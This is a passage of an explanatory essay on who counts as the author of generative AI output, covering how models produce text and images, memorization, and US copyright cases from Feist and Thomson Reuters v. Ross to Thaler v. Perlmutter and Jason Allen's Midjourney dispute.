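# How much transformation makes an AI system the author of its output

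## What it means to ask who authored an AI output

A generative AI system is a computer program that produces text, images, sound or video in response to instructions. Its output depends on the material a company trained it on, the company's design choices, the user's instructions, and the computation that runs when a request comes in. To ask who authored the output is to ask who or what people should attribute it to. The answer can matter to someone who wants to own and sell the output, or to someone who wants compensation for harm it caused. A common intuition is that an output that repeats a source belongs to the source's writer, while one that departs far enough from every source belongs to whoever or whatever made the change. This leaves open how far the output must depart from its sources, and who or what then counts as its author.

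Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to describe a small publishing house, and the answer contains three passages that look the same on the screen. Passage (a) is the opening paragraph of a novel that the firm published and that is still in copyright, reproduced word for word without quotation marks. Passage (b) summarizes, in fresh wording, three news articles about the firm's sale to a larger rival. Passage (c) falsely states that a court convicted the firm's director of stealing authors' royalties, an accusation that appears in no book, article or web page.

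### How models produce text and images

The assistant produces text with a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so at first the function produces gibberish. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) explains how training changes them, using a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number. The model predicts each token after the first from the tokens before it. The training program compares the prediction with what Austen wrote and shifts the weights slightly to make the right token more probable. For example, "people" becomes slightly more probable after "There are few". Another text may continue the same three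 words with "sights sadder than a ruined book", and training on that text shifts the weights again.

After very many such steps, the weights reflect patterns that many texts share. Developers want this because it helps the model generalize, producing correct or coherent output on cases that were not in the training data. But the procedure is not limited to learning shared patterns. The U.S. Copyright Office draws on an explanation by A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, who study copyright and machine learning. They explain that learned patterns range from highly abstract to highly specific, and that at the specific end the pattern is the training text itself. Researchers call that memorization, and how much of it occurs has to be measured.

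Once trained, the model only computes, for a given sequence of tokens, how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, a 2024 paper, gives the example of "Once upon a time", after which "there" gets a very high probability. The surrounding software picks a token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *LLMs Unplugged* (2026), a teaching pack from the Australian National University, has students do this by hand. They fill a grid with counts of which word follows which, find the row for the current word, roll dice to pick the next word in proportion to the counts, write it down and repeat. The grid uses only one preceding word, whereas a large model can use thousands. In a chat, the preceding text is the whole conversation so far, laid out like a script with speaker tags, and the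 assistant's reply continues that script.

The probability of a complete passage follows by multiplication, as *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) sets out:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}P(x_k\mid x_1,\dots,x_{k-1})$$

Here $x_k$ is the token at position $k$, and in a chat every factor also depends on the prompt. If each token of a 100-token paragraph has a probability of 0.99 given the ones before it, the model produces the whole paragraph a little over a third of the time. If each has a probability of 0.5, the chance is less than one in $10^{30}$, so nobody should expect to see that paragraph twice. Passage (a) is like the first paragraph and passage (b) is like the second. The U.S. Copyright Office cites a test with Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", in which Meta's Llama 3 gave "green" a probability of 20% after "Colorless"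 and every later word more than 90%.

The same loop produces both recitation and fresh composition. It also produces passage (c), because a sentence about a director, a court and missing royalties can be probable, token by token, without being true. Most systems are non-deterministic (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024, *The Files are in the Computer*), so the next user to type the same question might get no accusation.

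Users reach the model through a larger system, which may add hidden instructions, filter inputs and outputs, and search the web. In the U.S. Copyright Office's example, a user asks which show won the 2024 Emmy for outstanding drama. The model writes search queries, and the system sends them to a search engine and adds the full text of the top articles to the prompt before the model answers. If passage (b) was produced this way, the three news articles were in the prompt and need never have been in the training data, unlike the novel's paragraph, which came from the model's weights.

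Some image generators work in much the same way, predicting image tokens one after another from a caption. Others are diffusion models, which developers train by adding random noise to captioned images and having the model predict the noise so that software can subtract it. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and a caption and removes noise until an image remains. A number called the seed fixes the initial noise. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) notes that changing only the seed, while keeping the user's caption the same, can change the picture in ways nobody foresaw.

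### The candidates

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2023) lists four possible answers to the question of who owns the copyright in an output: the writers and artists whose works went into training, a company that built or offered the system, the user, or no one. It excludes the program because US copyright law does not accept a computer as an author. Outside copyright, the program has to be considered as a possible author too.

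The writers of the training data have an obvious claim to passage (a), since the novelist wrote every word of it. For most outputs the claim is weak. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) describes such models as capturing token sequences that an enormous population of humans produced collectively, which makes it hard to trace an ordinary sentence to any one of them. According to Lee and colleagues, an output can resemble a training example only because the weights encode what that example was like. The system does not consult its training examples while it writes or splice together pieces of existing works, so the popular picture of an output as a collage is wrong.

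The user caused the answer to exist, and a user who wrote an elaborate prompt may have supplied much of what is good in it. *The algorithmic muse*, however, treats the prompt as "merely an initial condition" for a process that the user cannot predict. It also describes a compromise in the UK's 1988 copyright statute, which names the person who made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author. According to the article, that person is usually the user. In the publishing-house case, the user wrote one line and did not ask for the novel's paragraph or the accusation.

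The next candidates are the developer, which trains the model, and the operator, which offers it to users. They are often the same company, but firms such as Meta publish weights that anyone can download and deploy. Between them they chose the training data, the filters and the search tool. Lee and colleagues give the example of the website This Person Does Not Exist, which shows a new artificial face at every reload. A visitor who clicks "reload" contributes nothing to the face and is not its author. The people who made the site have the best claim to it, if anyone does. *Examining the Challenges of Intellectual Property in AI-Generated Productions* (2026) reports the objection that giving everything to the developer ignores users who contribute creatively. Also, no employee of the developer chose, or had seen, any sentence in the answer about the publishing house.

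Anyone who calls the system the author has to say what the system is. It could be the file of weights, the hardware running it or the branded product. In the abstract for Lehigh University's *Selfridge Lecture*, the philosopher David Chalmers instead describes the thing a user talks to as a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, tied to the memory of one conversation. On that view, the thing that might have authored the accusation began to exist when the user opened the chat. The legal scholars Carys Craig and Ian Kerr reject the idea that an AI can be an author. *The algorithmic muse* quotes their view that an "AI author" is a "category mistake", because authorship is a way humans relate to and communicate with one another.

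That leaves no one as the author. Klenk (2025) reports in *The Ethics of Generative AI* that some philosophers do call AI outputs authorless works. This answer is workable for questions of ownership, since anyone may copy a text that no one owns, but for the director in passage (c) it means there is no one to sue.

### Three meanings of "author"

The last point turns on an ambiguity. For Klenk, the status of author identifies where a work came from, allocates credit and blame for it, and anchors ownership. With human writers one person usually fills all these roles, so a single word does the job. A ghostwritten memoir already strains it: the publisher may hold the copyright, the celebrity on the cover may have to answer for a libel in chapter three, and somebody else wrote the sentences. For AI outputs it is best to keep three meanings apart:

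- the owner of copyright, who can stop others from copying the output;
- the legally responsible speaker, who must answer for what the output asserts;
- the agent whose act the output is, in the sense in which a person's deliberate statement is that person's act.

Much disagreement about AI authorship comes from confusing who answers for a text as its speaker, who owns it, and whose act the writing was. Duman, van Heerden and Bas (2026), in *The question of AI authorship*, report a consensus in publishing that a language model cannot be an author because it cannot bear responsibility for the work. This consensus concerns only the speaker. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) cites similar rules in journalism and science. A journalists' code of ethics asks members to take responsibility for accuracy, and a computing association holds all authors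 equally responsible for a paper. Neither rule settles who owns the text or whose act the writing was.

Literary theory has long been willing to set the author aside. Duman and colleagues recall a 1967 lecture in which the novelist Italo Calvino called writers "writing machines" and suggested that a mechanical device could replace him. They also discuss the critics Wimsatt and Beardsley, who held in 1946 that an author's intention is neither available nor desirable as a standard for judging a literary work. As the *Human-Centric Framework* notes, this debate concerns interpretation and doesn't affect writers' economic rights. It also doesn't support a claim to authorship by the person directing an AI system.

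Speaker and agent are harder to separate. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that responsibility for a chatbot's statements seems to fall most naturally on the chatbot, so either chatbots do not really speak or people must broaden what they mean by responsibility. Courts are not limited to these options, because for some harms they can make a company pay without finding that anyone intended the result. A legally responsible speaker therefore need not be the agent, and a ruling against a company would not show that the accusation was the company's act in the third sense.

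Credit and blame for the same output can differ. Klenk describes an argument by Porsdam Mann and colleagues that people who write with AI help expose themselves to blame for bad results without earning matching praise for good ones. Ordinary people seem to judge more leniently. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) cites research in which people attributed less authorship and less responsibility to a human creator as outside help increased, and the effect did not depend entirely on whether the helper was a person or an AI.

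### Two meanings of "transformation"

Transformation usually means distance from the sources: how far an output differs from the material behind it. There is also distance from the user's instructions. The Copyright Office relied on this second distance when it refused to register images made with the generator Midjourney. In the letter, which Lee and colleagues quote, it pointed to the "significant distance" between what a user may direct the program to create and what the program produces. (US lawyers also speak of "transformative use", a use of a work with a new purpose or character. That phrase belongs to the defence of fair use and is not a test of authorship.)

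An output's distance from its source and its distance from the user's instructions can vary separately. Passage (a) is identical to its source but far from the instructions, since the user wanted a description of a firm and got a paragraph from a novel. If the user had pasted in that paragraph and asked for it back, both distances would be zero. Passage (b) is close to what the user asked for, although the user dictated none of its sentences. Passage (c) is far from both the instructions and any source.

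An output's distance from its sources weakens the claim of the people who wrote them without strengthening the user's, and its distance from the instructions weakens the user's claim without strengthening the novelist's. Where both distances are large, as in (c), the remaining candidates are the company, the system and nobody, and more distance of either kind would not help to choose among them.

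Measuring how far an AI output is from its sources requires deciding what to compare, and copyright law has a settled rule for that. Copyright covers expression, meaning the wording or form an author gives a work, but not the underlying ideas and facts. The Ninth Circuit's *Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression* (2024), a model jury instruction for a US federal appeals circuit, uses the names and addresses in a telephone directory as its example of facts that nobody can copyright. It also quotes the Supreme Court: "No author may copyright his ideas or the facts he narrates." The expression must also be original, meaning that someone created it independently and with at least minimal creativity.

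In passage (b), anyone is therefore free to restate the price of the publishing house, the buyer's name and the date of the sale, but not the reporters' sentences. Swapping in synonyms would not be enough. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the right to control copying extends to versions with significant variations, as long as they remain substantially similar to the original. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) places the line for AI outputs between general inspiration and protected expression.

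Responsibility for a false statement calls for a different comparison, based on what the texts assert. If an assistant reworded passage (c) ten times, the director would be no better off, because the harm lies in what the passage asserts. Suppose one of the three news articles had contained the accusation and the summary in (b) had repeated it in new words. The summary might then count as very different from its source under copyright law but as the same statement under libel law.

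## How much change makes a new author in copyright

In copyright, the author is the person who first owns a work, and US law makes it easy to become one. The test of independent creation plus minimal creativity comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc* (1991). (The author must also be human, which nobody in that case had reason to discuss.)

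*Feist* concerned a telephone directory with about 7,700 white-pages listings, published by Rural, a phone company in northwest Kansas. Feist, which published larger regional directories, asked for a licence to use the listings and used them anyway when Rural refused. In Feist's book, 1,309 entries matched Rural's exactly, including four fictitious ones that Rural had planted to catch copiers. Although the copying was beyond doubt, Rural lost. Names and numbers are facts, which Rural had collected but not created, and the work of collecting them did not entitle it to copyright. Alphabetical order was also too ordinary to count as creative.

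"Independently" means only that the author did not copy. The work need not be new. In the Court's example, two poets who do not know of each other write identical poems. Both poems are original, and each poet has a copyright. The difference between two texts is therefore not enough to show whether the second has its own author. The amount of change matters only when someone works from an earlier text or picture.

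### Working from an earlier work

Lawyers call a translation, summary or adaptation a derivative work, and its maker can own only what he or she added. Judge Frank (1951), in *Alfred Bell & Co. Ltd. v. Catalda Fine Arts, Inc.*, explained how small that addition can be. Alfred Bell sold mezzotint engravings of paintings that had long been free to copy. Catalda copied the engravings and argued that a reproduction of a painting anyone could copy could have no copyright. Frank disagreed, holding that the engraver needed only a "distinguishable variation" from the painting, something more than "merely trivial" and recognizably the engraver's own. Artistic merit and intention were irrelevant. If a copyist's bad eyesight or a clap of thunder spoils the likeness, Frank wrote, the copyist may adopt the result and copyright it.

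Twenty-five years later, the same appeals court read the rule more strictly. In *Batlin v. Snyder* (1976), Jeffrey Snyder claimed copyright in a plastic version of a nineteenth-century cast-iron Uncle Sam coin bank. Snyder's bank was about two inches shorter, its carpetbag had a different shape, and its eagle held leaves instead of arrows. Anyone could tell the two banks apart, so on a literal reading of the rule Snyder had a distinguishable variation. The majority still called the changes trivial. It worried that a person who could get a copyright for such small changes would alter a few details of an old work that anyone was free to copy, then sue everyone else who copied the original.

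In *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008), Meshwerks had built digital wireframe models of Toyota vehicles for use in advertising. It measured each vehicle, then spent 80 to 100 hours correcting the model by hand because the measurements alone gave too crude a likeness. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, accepted that the work took skill but ruled that it earned no copyright. Meshwerks had set out to match Toyota's designs exactly and had succeeded, and it had chosen no lighting, angle or background, so the models contained nothing that came from Meshwerks.

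The ruling that an engraver startled by thunder can be an author is compatible with the ruling that a team of skilled modellers cannot. The engraver's print contains something that is neither in the painting nor in anyone else's work, while the perfect model of a car does not. *Batlin* is harder to reconcile with these rulings, because Snyder's changes were visible and his own. The majority drew the line where it did partly because of the lawsuits it foresaw, so nobody could have found that line just by comparing the two banks.

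### The Westlaw headnotes

A dispute over training data led to the most detailed recent application of these rules. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in a court's opinion. Nobody owns copyright in the opinions. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, asked to license Westlaw's content to train a competing AI search engine, but Thomson Reuters refused. Ross then bought about 25,000 memos from LegalEase, another company. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, graded as answers from "great" to "irrelevant". LegalEase's writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions.

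When a lawyer typed a question, Ross's system returned passages that judges had already written. The system was not generative, so no court in the case had to say who authored an AI's output. But the human texts behind it show the problem of transformation unusually clearly, because an editor slightly rewords a judge's text and a memo writer then slightly rewords the editor's version.

The case went first to a federal trial court in Delaware, where an appeals judge was sitting as the trial judge. That judge, Bibas (2025), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, had to decide whether the questions came from the headnotes or from the opinions. The real headnotes and questions are under seal, so Bibas made up an example from a sentence in *Feist*. Broken into its parts, it looks like this:

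| Part of the sentence | Opinion | Headnote | Memo question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | "Original, as the term is used in copyright" | "Originality, for copyright purposes" | "Does originality for copyright purposes mean" |
| Creation | "independently created by the author" | "independently created" | "independently created" |
| Contrast with copying | "as opposed to copied from other works" | left out | left out |
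| Creativity | "possesses at least some minimal degree of creativity" | "has some minimal degree of creativity" | "has some minimal degree of creativity" |

The editor of this headnote changed "original" to "originality", dropped the contrast with copying and replaced "possesses at least" with "has". The question repeats all three changes. A writer working from the opinion would be unlikely to make the same three, so the repetition is good evidence that the writer worked from the headnote. But these few changes are also nearly all of the headnote's wording that the editor could claim.

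Bibas changed his mind about whether that was enough to make the editor an author. In 2023 he thought the answer depended on how much a headnote overlapped with the opinion, and he left it to a jury. In 2025 he held that every headnote is original and compared the editor to a sculptor. A block of marble has no copyright, but a sculptor who decides what to cut away and what to leave gets one in the statue. On this reasoning, even a headnote that repeats the opinion word for word has an author, because an editor picked those words out of the whole.

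The comparison with sculpture is weakest for word-for-word headnotes. A sculptor carves a statue that wasn't in the marble before, but the editor of such a headnote only chooses a sentence the judge had already written. In *Feist*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that choosing can be creative, but it was describing collections of facts, where copyright covers the selection and arrangement but not the individual facts. Bibas treated a single selected sentence as a work in its own right. This did not affect the outcome, because he granted Thomson Reuters no judgment on verbatim headnotes.

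Judge Bibas applied the broad rule cautiously. Thomson Reuters had accused Ross of infringing 21,787 headnotes but asked for judgment without trial on only two batches, of 5,367 and 2,830. Bibas left the first batch for trial because Thomson Reuters's argument did not show that the memo questions had copied those headnotes. For the second, Ross's own expert had reported that the questions closely resembled the headnotes and that the headnotes differed significantly from the opinions. Bibas compared the texts for all 2,830 headnotes one by one and found infringement of 2,243, or 79%. In these, the question followed the headnote very closely and did not follow the opinion, so no reasonable jury could disagree. A jury could have decided the other 587 either way, so they were not wins for Ross. Bibas did not say how much overlap separated the two groups.

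On 29 September 2026 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit affirmed the ruling. Ross no longer disputed that LegalEase's writers had copied, so the court had to decide whether the headnotes were original and whether Ross's use of them was fair. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The passages on originality that Jacobs (2026) quotes in *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* are about how editors chose which legal issue a headnote would cover and how much background and reasoning it needed to make sense without the opinion. The court found the minimal "creative spark" in those choices. This reasoning is stronger than the sculptor comparison because it applies to editors who composed something and need not extend to those who only excerpted.

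The headnotes also differ from the Toyota models in how much choice accuracy left their makers. Westlaw's editors aimed at accuracy too, and Montgomery-Reeves notes that their guidelines told them to generally follow the court's language. But an editor can describe an opinion accurately in many ways, by choosing which facts to include, while an exact model of a car has to include everything.

### Too few ways to say it

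Critics of the ruling reply that a single point of law leaves an editor little choice. Copyright's merger rule covers that situation. If an idea can be expressed in only one way, or very few, owning the words would amount to owning the idea, so the law protects neither.

Ross's side pressed this point hard on appeal. The first question was whether "a short quote or paraphrase of a judicial holding" is copyrightable at all, according to *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, a page on ChatGPT Is Eating the World that tracks the case. The *Thomson Reuters v ROSS Innovators Amici Brief* (2025) relies on merger as well as lack of originality, and the lawyer Heather Meeker (2025) argued in a separate brief that short summaries are not original enough. On the other side, the American National Standards Institute (2025) and its co-signatories argued that the public's ownership of the law does not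 extend to what private writers say about it.

Bibas briefly rejected the merger defence because there are many ways to express a point of law. After the Third Circuit affirmed, Dave Hansen published Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) under a headline saying that the court "Gets Merger Wrong".

The sentence in the table is a fair test of who is right. Other wordings exist, as Bibas said. For example, a work is original if its maker did not copy it and showed a little imagination. But "minimal degree of creativity" is the legal standard, and a lawyer who replaces it with "a little imagination" may have changed the rule, so there are far fewer accurate wordings than grammatical ones. The merger objection therefore looks strong for a one-sentence definition like this, but weak for a headnote that condenses several pages of facts and reasoning into 800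 characters, the limit in Westlaw's guidelines. The part of the ruling most open to criticism is that Bibas rejected merger for all 2,243 headnotes at once, even though he compared them individually for copying.

The rule of the two poets partly answers the worry that Thomson Reuters now owns points of law. Anyone who reads the opinion and independently writes a summary owns that summary and infringes nothing, even if it matches a Westlaw headnote word for word. Frank made the same point about identical works in 1951. In practice, the second writer might have trouble proving that they never saw the headnote, which is close to the problem that troubled the majority in *Batlin*.

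### What remains of the old work

The rules so far concern what the second person added, but infringement depends on what that person took from the original. The copyright owner must prove that the second person copied the work and that the result is substantially similar to the original's protected parts. Courts in the Third Circuit judge similarity from the viewpoint of an ordinary user of the product, and Bibas, as a lawyer and judge, could claim to be an ordinary user of headnotes.

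The less protected expression a work contains, the closer a copy must be to infringe. Ross argued that headnotes contain so little protected expression that only a virtually identical question could infringe. Bibas accepted the principle but did not adopt Ross's formula. A film can therefore infringe a novel without sharing a line of dialogue, while a memo question may have to follow a headnote almost word for word. Scholars have tried to define similarity formally, but the courts in this case did not.

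Since the comparison is about what remains of the old work, adding new material does not cure an infringement. For example, Alfred Hitchcock's film *Rear Window* (1954) was based on a short story by Cornell Woolrich, and Hitchcock and the screenwriter added enough to give the film a valid copyright of its own. Woolrich died before the copyright in the story came up for renewal, and a literary agent, Sheldon Abend, later bought the renewed rights. The film's owners kept distributing it without Abend's permission, and in *Stewart v. Abend* (1990) the Supreme Court ruled that this infringed the copyright in the story. The film's owners still owned everything that Hitchcock's team had added, and Abend could not copy that without their permission.

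Permission also affects whether someone owns a new work. Hitchcock had a licence to make *Rear Window*, which matters because under the US statute, copyright does not extend to any part of a new work that uses earlier material unlawfully. A translator who has the novelist's permission owns the translation. Without permission, the translator owns nothing in it and infringes the novelist's copyright, even if the text is identical to an authorised translation. A change large enough to make someone an author therefore may not make that person an owner, and comparing the texts would not show whether it did.

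### What the copying is for

Someone who has taken too much from a work can still claim fair use. US courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original, how much of it the person took, and the effect on the market for it. Courts consider whether a use is transformative under the first factor, where the word refers to a new purpose or character, however big or small the change.

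The rap group 2 Live Crew recorded a parody of Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman", copying its opening line and bass riff. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a commercial parody can be fair use, since a parodist comments on the original and has to copy enough for listeners to recognize it. *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) concerned a silkscreen portrait of the musician Prince that Warhol made from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, cropping it, flattening it and adding bold colour. Despite these conspicuous changes, the Court held that the first fair use factor, the purpose and character of the use, favoured Goldsmith. The foundation had licensed the picture to a magazine to illustrate a story about Prince, and photographers license portraits for the same purpose.

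The Court ruled only on that licence. It expressed no view on whether Warhol had been entitled to make the portrait, or whether a museum could show it. Using the same picture can thus be fair in one setting and unfair in another. Authorship does not depend on how a picture is used, so transformative use is no guide to who the author is.

Ross's case shows even more clearly that a large change need not make a use transformative. Ross had turned the headnotes into numerical data about relationships among legal words, and no user ever saw a headnote. Few physical or textual changes are larger. Bibas nevertheless found the use not transformative, because Ross was building a legal research tool to compete with an existing one. Ross pointed to earlier cases in which programmers had lawfully copied software as an intermediate step. Bibas replied that those programmers had to copy the code to reach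 the unprotected functions inside it, whereas Ross could have written its own summaries of the opinions. The Third Circuit agreed about the outcome, and Jacobs quotes its description of the use as "minimally transformative at best".

Copying only a small share of the headnotes did not win Ross the case either. In its petition to the appeals court, ROSS Intelligence (2025) stressed that it used 0.076% of more than 28 million headnotes, but Bibas had already called such percentages neither necessary nor sufficient. Ross instead won the factor on amount because its product did not show headnotes to the public. It also won the factor on the nature of the original, since headnotes are not very creative. It lost on purpose and market harm, the two factors that count most. Both courts pointed out that the system was not generative, but according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond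 Westlaw Content Fight*, copyright lawyers expect parties in other AI lawsuits to test the reasoning almost immediately.

### The publishing-house answer

Suppose first that a freelance writer, not an AI assistant, wrote the answer about the publishing house. The freelancer is not the author of passage (a), the novel's opening paragraph, because it doesn't vary the original even trivially. The freelancer could claim to have hit on the same words independently, like the second poet, but no court would believe it. In *Heim v. Universal Pictures Co.* (1946), a Second Circuit case about two songs, the judges remarked that one brief shared phrase can be idiosyncratic enough to rule out coincidence, and here a whole paragraph matches.

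The paragraph is clearly similar enough to infringe. Fair use is the only defence left, and it would depend on what the freelancer was using the paragraph for. A critic who quotes the paragraph in order to criticise it has a good case, but a freelancer who passes off the same words as part of a company profile has a poor one.

Passage (b), the summary of three news articles, easily makes the freelancer an author. Choosing which facts to keep from three reports and putting them into words involves more decisions than writing most headnotes. The summary probably infringes nothing, because the freelancer took only facts and used fresh wording. But if the freelancer borrowed a reporter's vivid description of the director, that description would still belong to the reporter or the newspaper. The U.S. Supreme Court in *Feist* recalled a similar split in President Ford's memoirs, where others could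 copy the historical facts but not Ford's "subjective descriptions and portraits of public figures". And if one sentence gives only the buyer, the price and the date, there are so few natural ways to write it that merger may leave that sentence with no owner, even if the freelancer owns the summary as a whole.

The novelist is still the only author of passage (a) when the AI assistant produces it. The defense of independent creation is, if anything, weaker, because the novel was in the training data. Which person or company is liable for the copying is a separate question.

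For passage (b), the comparison with the news articles also gives the same result as before, since a court would compare the same words. If the system had fetched the articles and put them in the prompt, nobody would need to infer that it had access to them. The claim to own the summary does change. Westlaw's editors became authors by deciding what to include and how to word it. Neither the user who typed one line about a publishing house nor anyone at the developer made those decisions, so the summary can have no author even if it is far enough from its sources to infringe no one's copyright.

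## How much human control copyright requires

The user who typed one line about a publishing house owns no copyright in the summary the AI system returned. It is harder to say what that user would have had to do to become the summary's author, which in copyright means its first owner. US courts began answering this kind of question in the 1880s, in disputes over photographs.

### From the camera to the Creativity Machine

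Napoleon Sarony photographed Oscar Wilde in 1882, and a lithographic company sold copies of the portrait without permission. When Sarony sued, the company argued that a photograph has no author because a machine makes it. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884). According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), the Court defined an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin" and then listed what Sarony had contributed to the portrait. He had posed Wilde, arranged the costume and draperies, and drawn out the expression on Wilde's face.

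By 1965 Abraham Kaminstein, the head of the Copyright Office, was asking whether a computer was only an "assisting instrument" or had itself conceived and executed the expression. For decades, the closest cases to reach the courts were about a monkey that photographed itself, a book supposedly written by spiritual beings, and a wildflower garden. The courts refused copyright in the photographs, the spirits' messages and the garden, but allowed it for the way people had compiled the messages.

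In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register copyright in a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He listed the Creativity Machine, a program he had built, as the only author and himself as the owner, and stated that the program had made the picture autonomously. The Copyright Office refused. A trial court upheld the refusal in 2023, and a federal appeals court did the same on 18 March 2025.

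In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit had to interpret the word "author" in the Copyright Act of 1976, which doesn't define it. Judge Millett inferred its meaning from the rest of the Act. Copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and a surviving spouse and children can exercise some of the rights afterwards. A transfer needs the owner's signature, and joint authors must intend to merge their contributions. Millett reasoned that these provisions assume a human author, because machines have no lifespan, family, signature or intentions. Where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools that have owners. The Copyright Office had also formally required human authors since 1973, and Millett inferred that Congress adopted that meaning in 1976.

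Millett conceded that none of these features is necessary for authorship. Many authors have no children, and married women in the nineteenth century wrote books that qualified for copyright even when the law barred them from owning the copyright. She argued that the provisions, read together, indicate that an author must be human. Her argument concerns what Congress meant in 1976, not whether Thaler's picture was creative. Congress could decide differently, and Millett mentioned Data, the android in *Star Trek*, as an example of the kind of machine that might one day give it reason to.

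Thaler's best reply was that some legal authors are already not human, because the Act lets a company count as the author of what its employees create. Millett pointed out that the Act says the employer is "considered the author", which presupposes that a human created the work first. By the same reasoning, the company behind an AI assistant could not claim the publishing-house summary as its employees' work, because no employee wrote it.

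Most AI output falls outside this ruling. Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but he raised the point too late for the court to consider. The D.C. Circuit did not decide whether the Constitution requires a human author or how much a person must contribute. It called disputes over contribution "neither here nor there" because the application named only a machine as the author. But the court did say that people can own works they make with AI's help, so Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a commentary, predicts that the ruling's practical effect will be "thin". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*), leaving the ruling in force without endorsing it.

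### Why a prompt is not enough

The U.S. Copyright Office's report of January 2025 is the country's most detailed guidance on works with some human contribution. *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) gives the test as whether "a human author has determined sufficient expressive elements". Expressive elements are details such as a sentence's phrasing or a figure's pose.

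To apply this test to prompts, the U.S. Copyright Office turned to cases about commissioned work. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), a charity conceived a sculpture and gave the sculptor detailed suggestions. The courts treated the suggestions as ideas, which nobody can own, and the sculptor as an author. In *Andrien* (1991), a man told a printer exactly how to rescale and relabel a collection of maps. He was the author even though the printer did the physical work, because that work was only transcription. The Office decided that someone who prompts an AI system is in the charity's position, since the system does what the sculptor did.

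The Office illustrated this with a picture it made using Google's Gemini. Its prompt described a "bespectacled cat in a robe reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe" and specified stormy weather, detailed wood, soft light and sharp focus.

| Feature | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| A cat with glasses, a robe, a newspaper and a pipe | The prompt |
| Highly detailed wood | The prompt asked for it, but the picture lacks it |
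| The cat's breed, colouring, size and pose | The system |
| The cat's facial features and expression | The system |
| A human hand holding the newspaper | The system |

When the Office entered the same prompt again, it got a very different cat. In its view, revising the prompt many times would not help, because each attempt still leaves the result to chance and, under *Feist*, hard work alone does not earn copyright.

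Some people who commented on the Office's plans cited Judge Frank's remark that an engraver startled by thunder may adopt the accidental result, and argued that a user who accepts an output adopts it in the same way. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, compared this to searching a gallery for a painting of an elephant at sunset, where finding the right painting does not make the shopper its painter. The Kernochan Center, a copyright research centre at Columbia University, objected that one prompt can produce any number of pictures, so a right in all of them would come close to a copyright in a method, which the statute rules out.

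Pamela Samuelson and two other law professors argued that a user should count as the author if the prompt is detailed enough for the output to reflect the user's own conception. The U.S. Copyright Office accepted that a detailed prompt can contain the expression a user wants, but objected that the prompt does not control how the system turns those words into a picture.

The cat is an easy case for the Office because much of the prompt consists of stock phrases about lighting and sharpness. A user could have asked for a thin ginger cat facing left with both paws on the newspaper, and the user, rather than the system, would have decided each of those details that the system followed. No prompt could settle every detail, but photographers don't do so either, as Sarony did not design Wilde's face when he photographed him. Gaps in a prompt therefore cannot defeat a user's claim on their own. The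 claim depends on how much of the expression the user did settle, and the Office gives no figure for how much is enough.

The Office acknowledged that control also differs from predictability. Jackson Pollock could not foresee where every drop of paint would land, but he chose the colours and the number of layers and directed the paint with his own movements, so he was the author of his paintings. With some image generators, by contrast, a user who fixes the seed, the number that starts the process, gets nearly the same picture from the same prompt every time. That user can predict the picture without having decided what it looks like.

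### Jason Allen's 624 prompts

The main court challenge to the U.S. Copyright Office's view of prompts comes from Jason Allen, whose picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won an art prize at the Colorado State Fair. The Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Allen made it. He entered prompts into the image generator Midjourney at least 624 times, and each attempt returned four pictures, about 2,500 in all. Allen chose one, had Midjourney generate variations of it and accepted one of those. He then enlarged it, adjusted details in Photoshop and enlarged it again.

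The Office agreed that Allen had contributed some authorship. It was willing to consider registering that part if he disclaimed the AI-generated material, which takes only a brief statement on the form. Allen wanted copyright in the whole picture, so he refused and sued in 2024. The Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter* reports that he moved for judgment on 25 August 2025 and that Edward Lee, a law professor, filed a brief in support.

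Allen relied heavily on a comparison with photography. Photographers also work through a machine, and many good photographs depend on luck. Allen argued that if chance does not prevent a photographer from holding copyright, it should not prevent him either. He also cited Frank's example of the thunderclap and said that he had refined his idea over 600 times.

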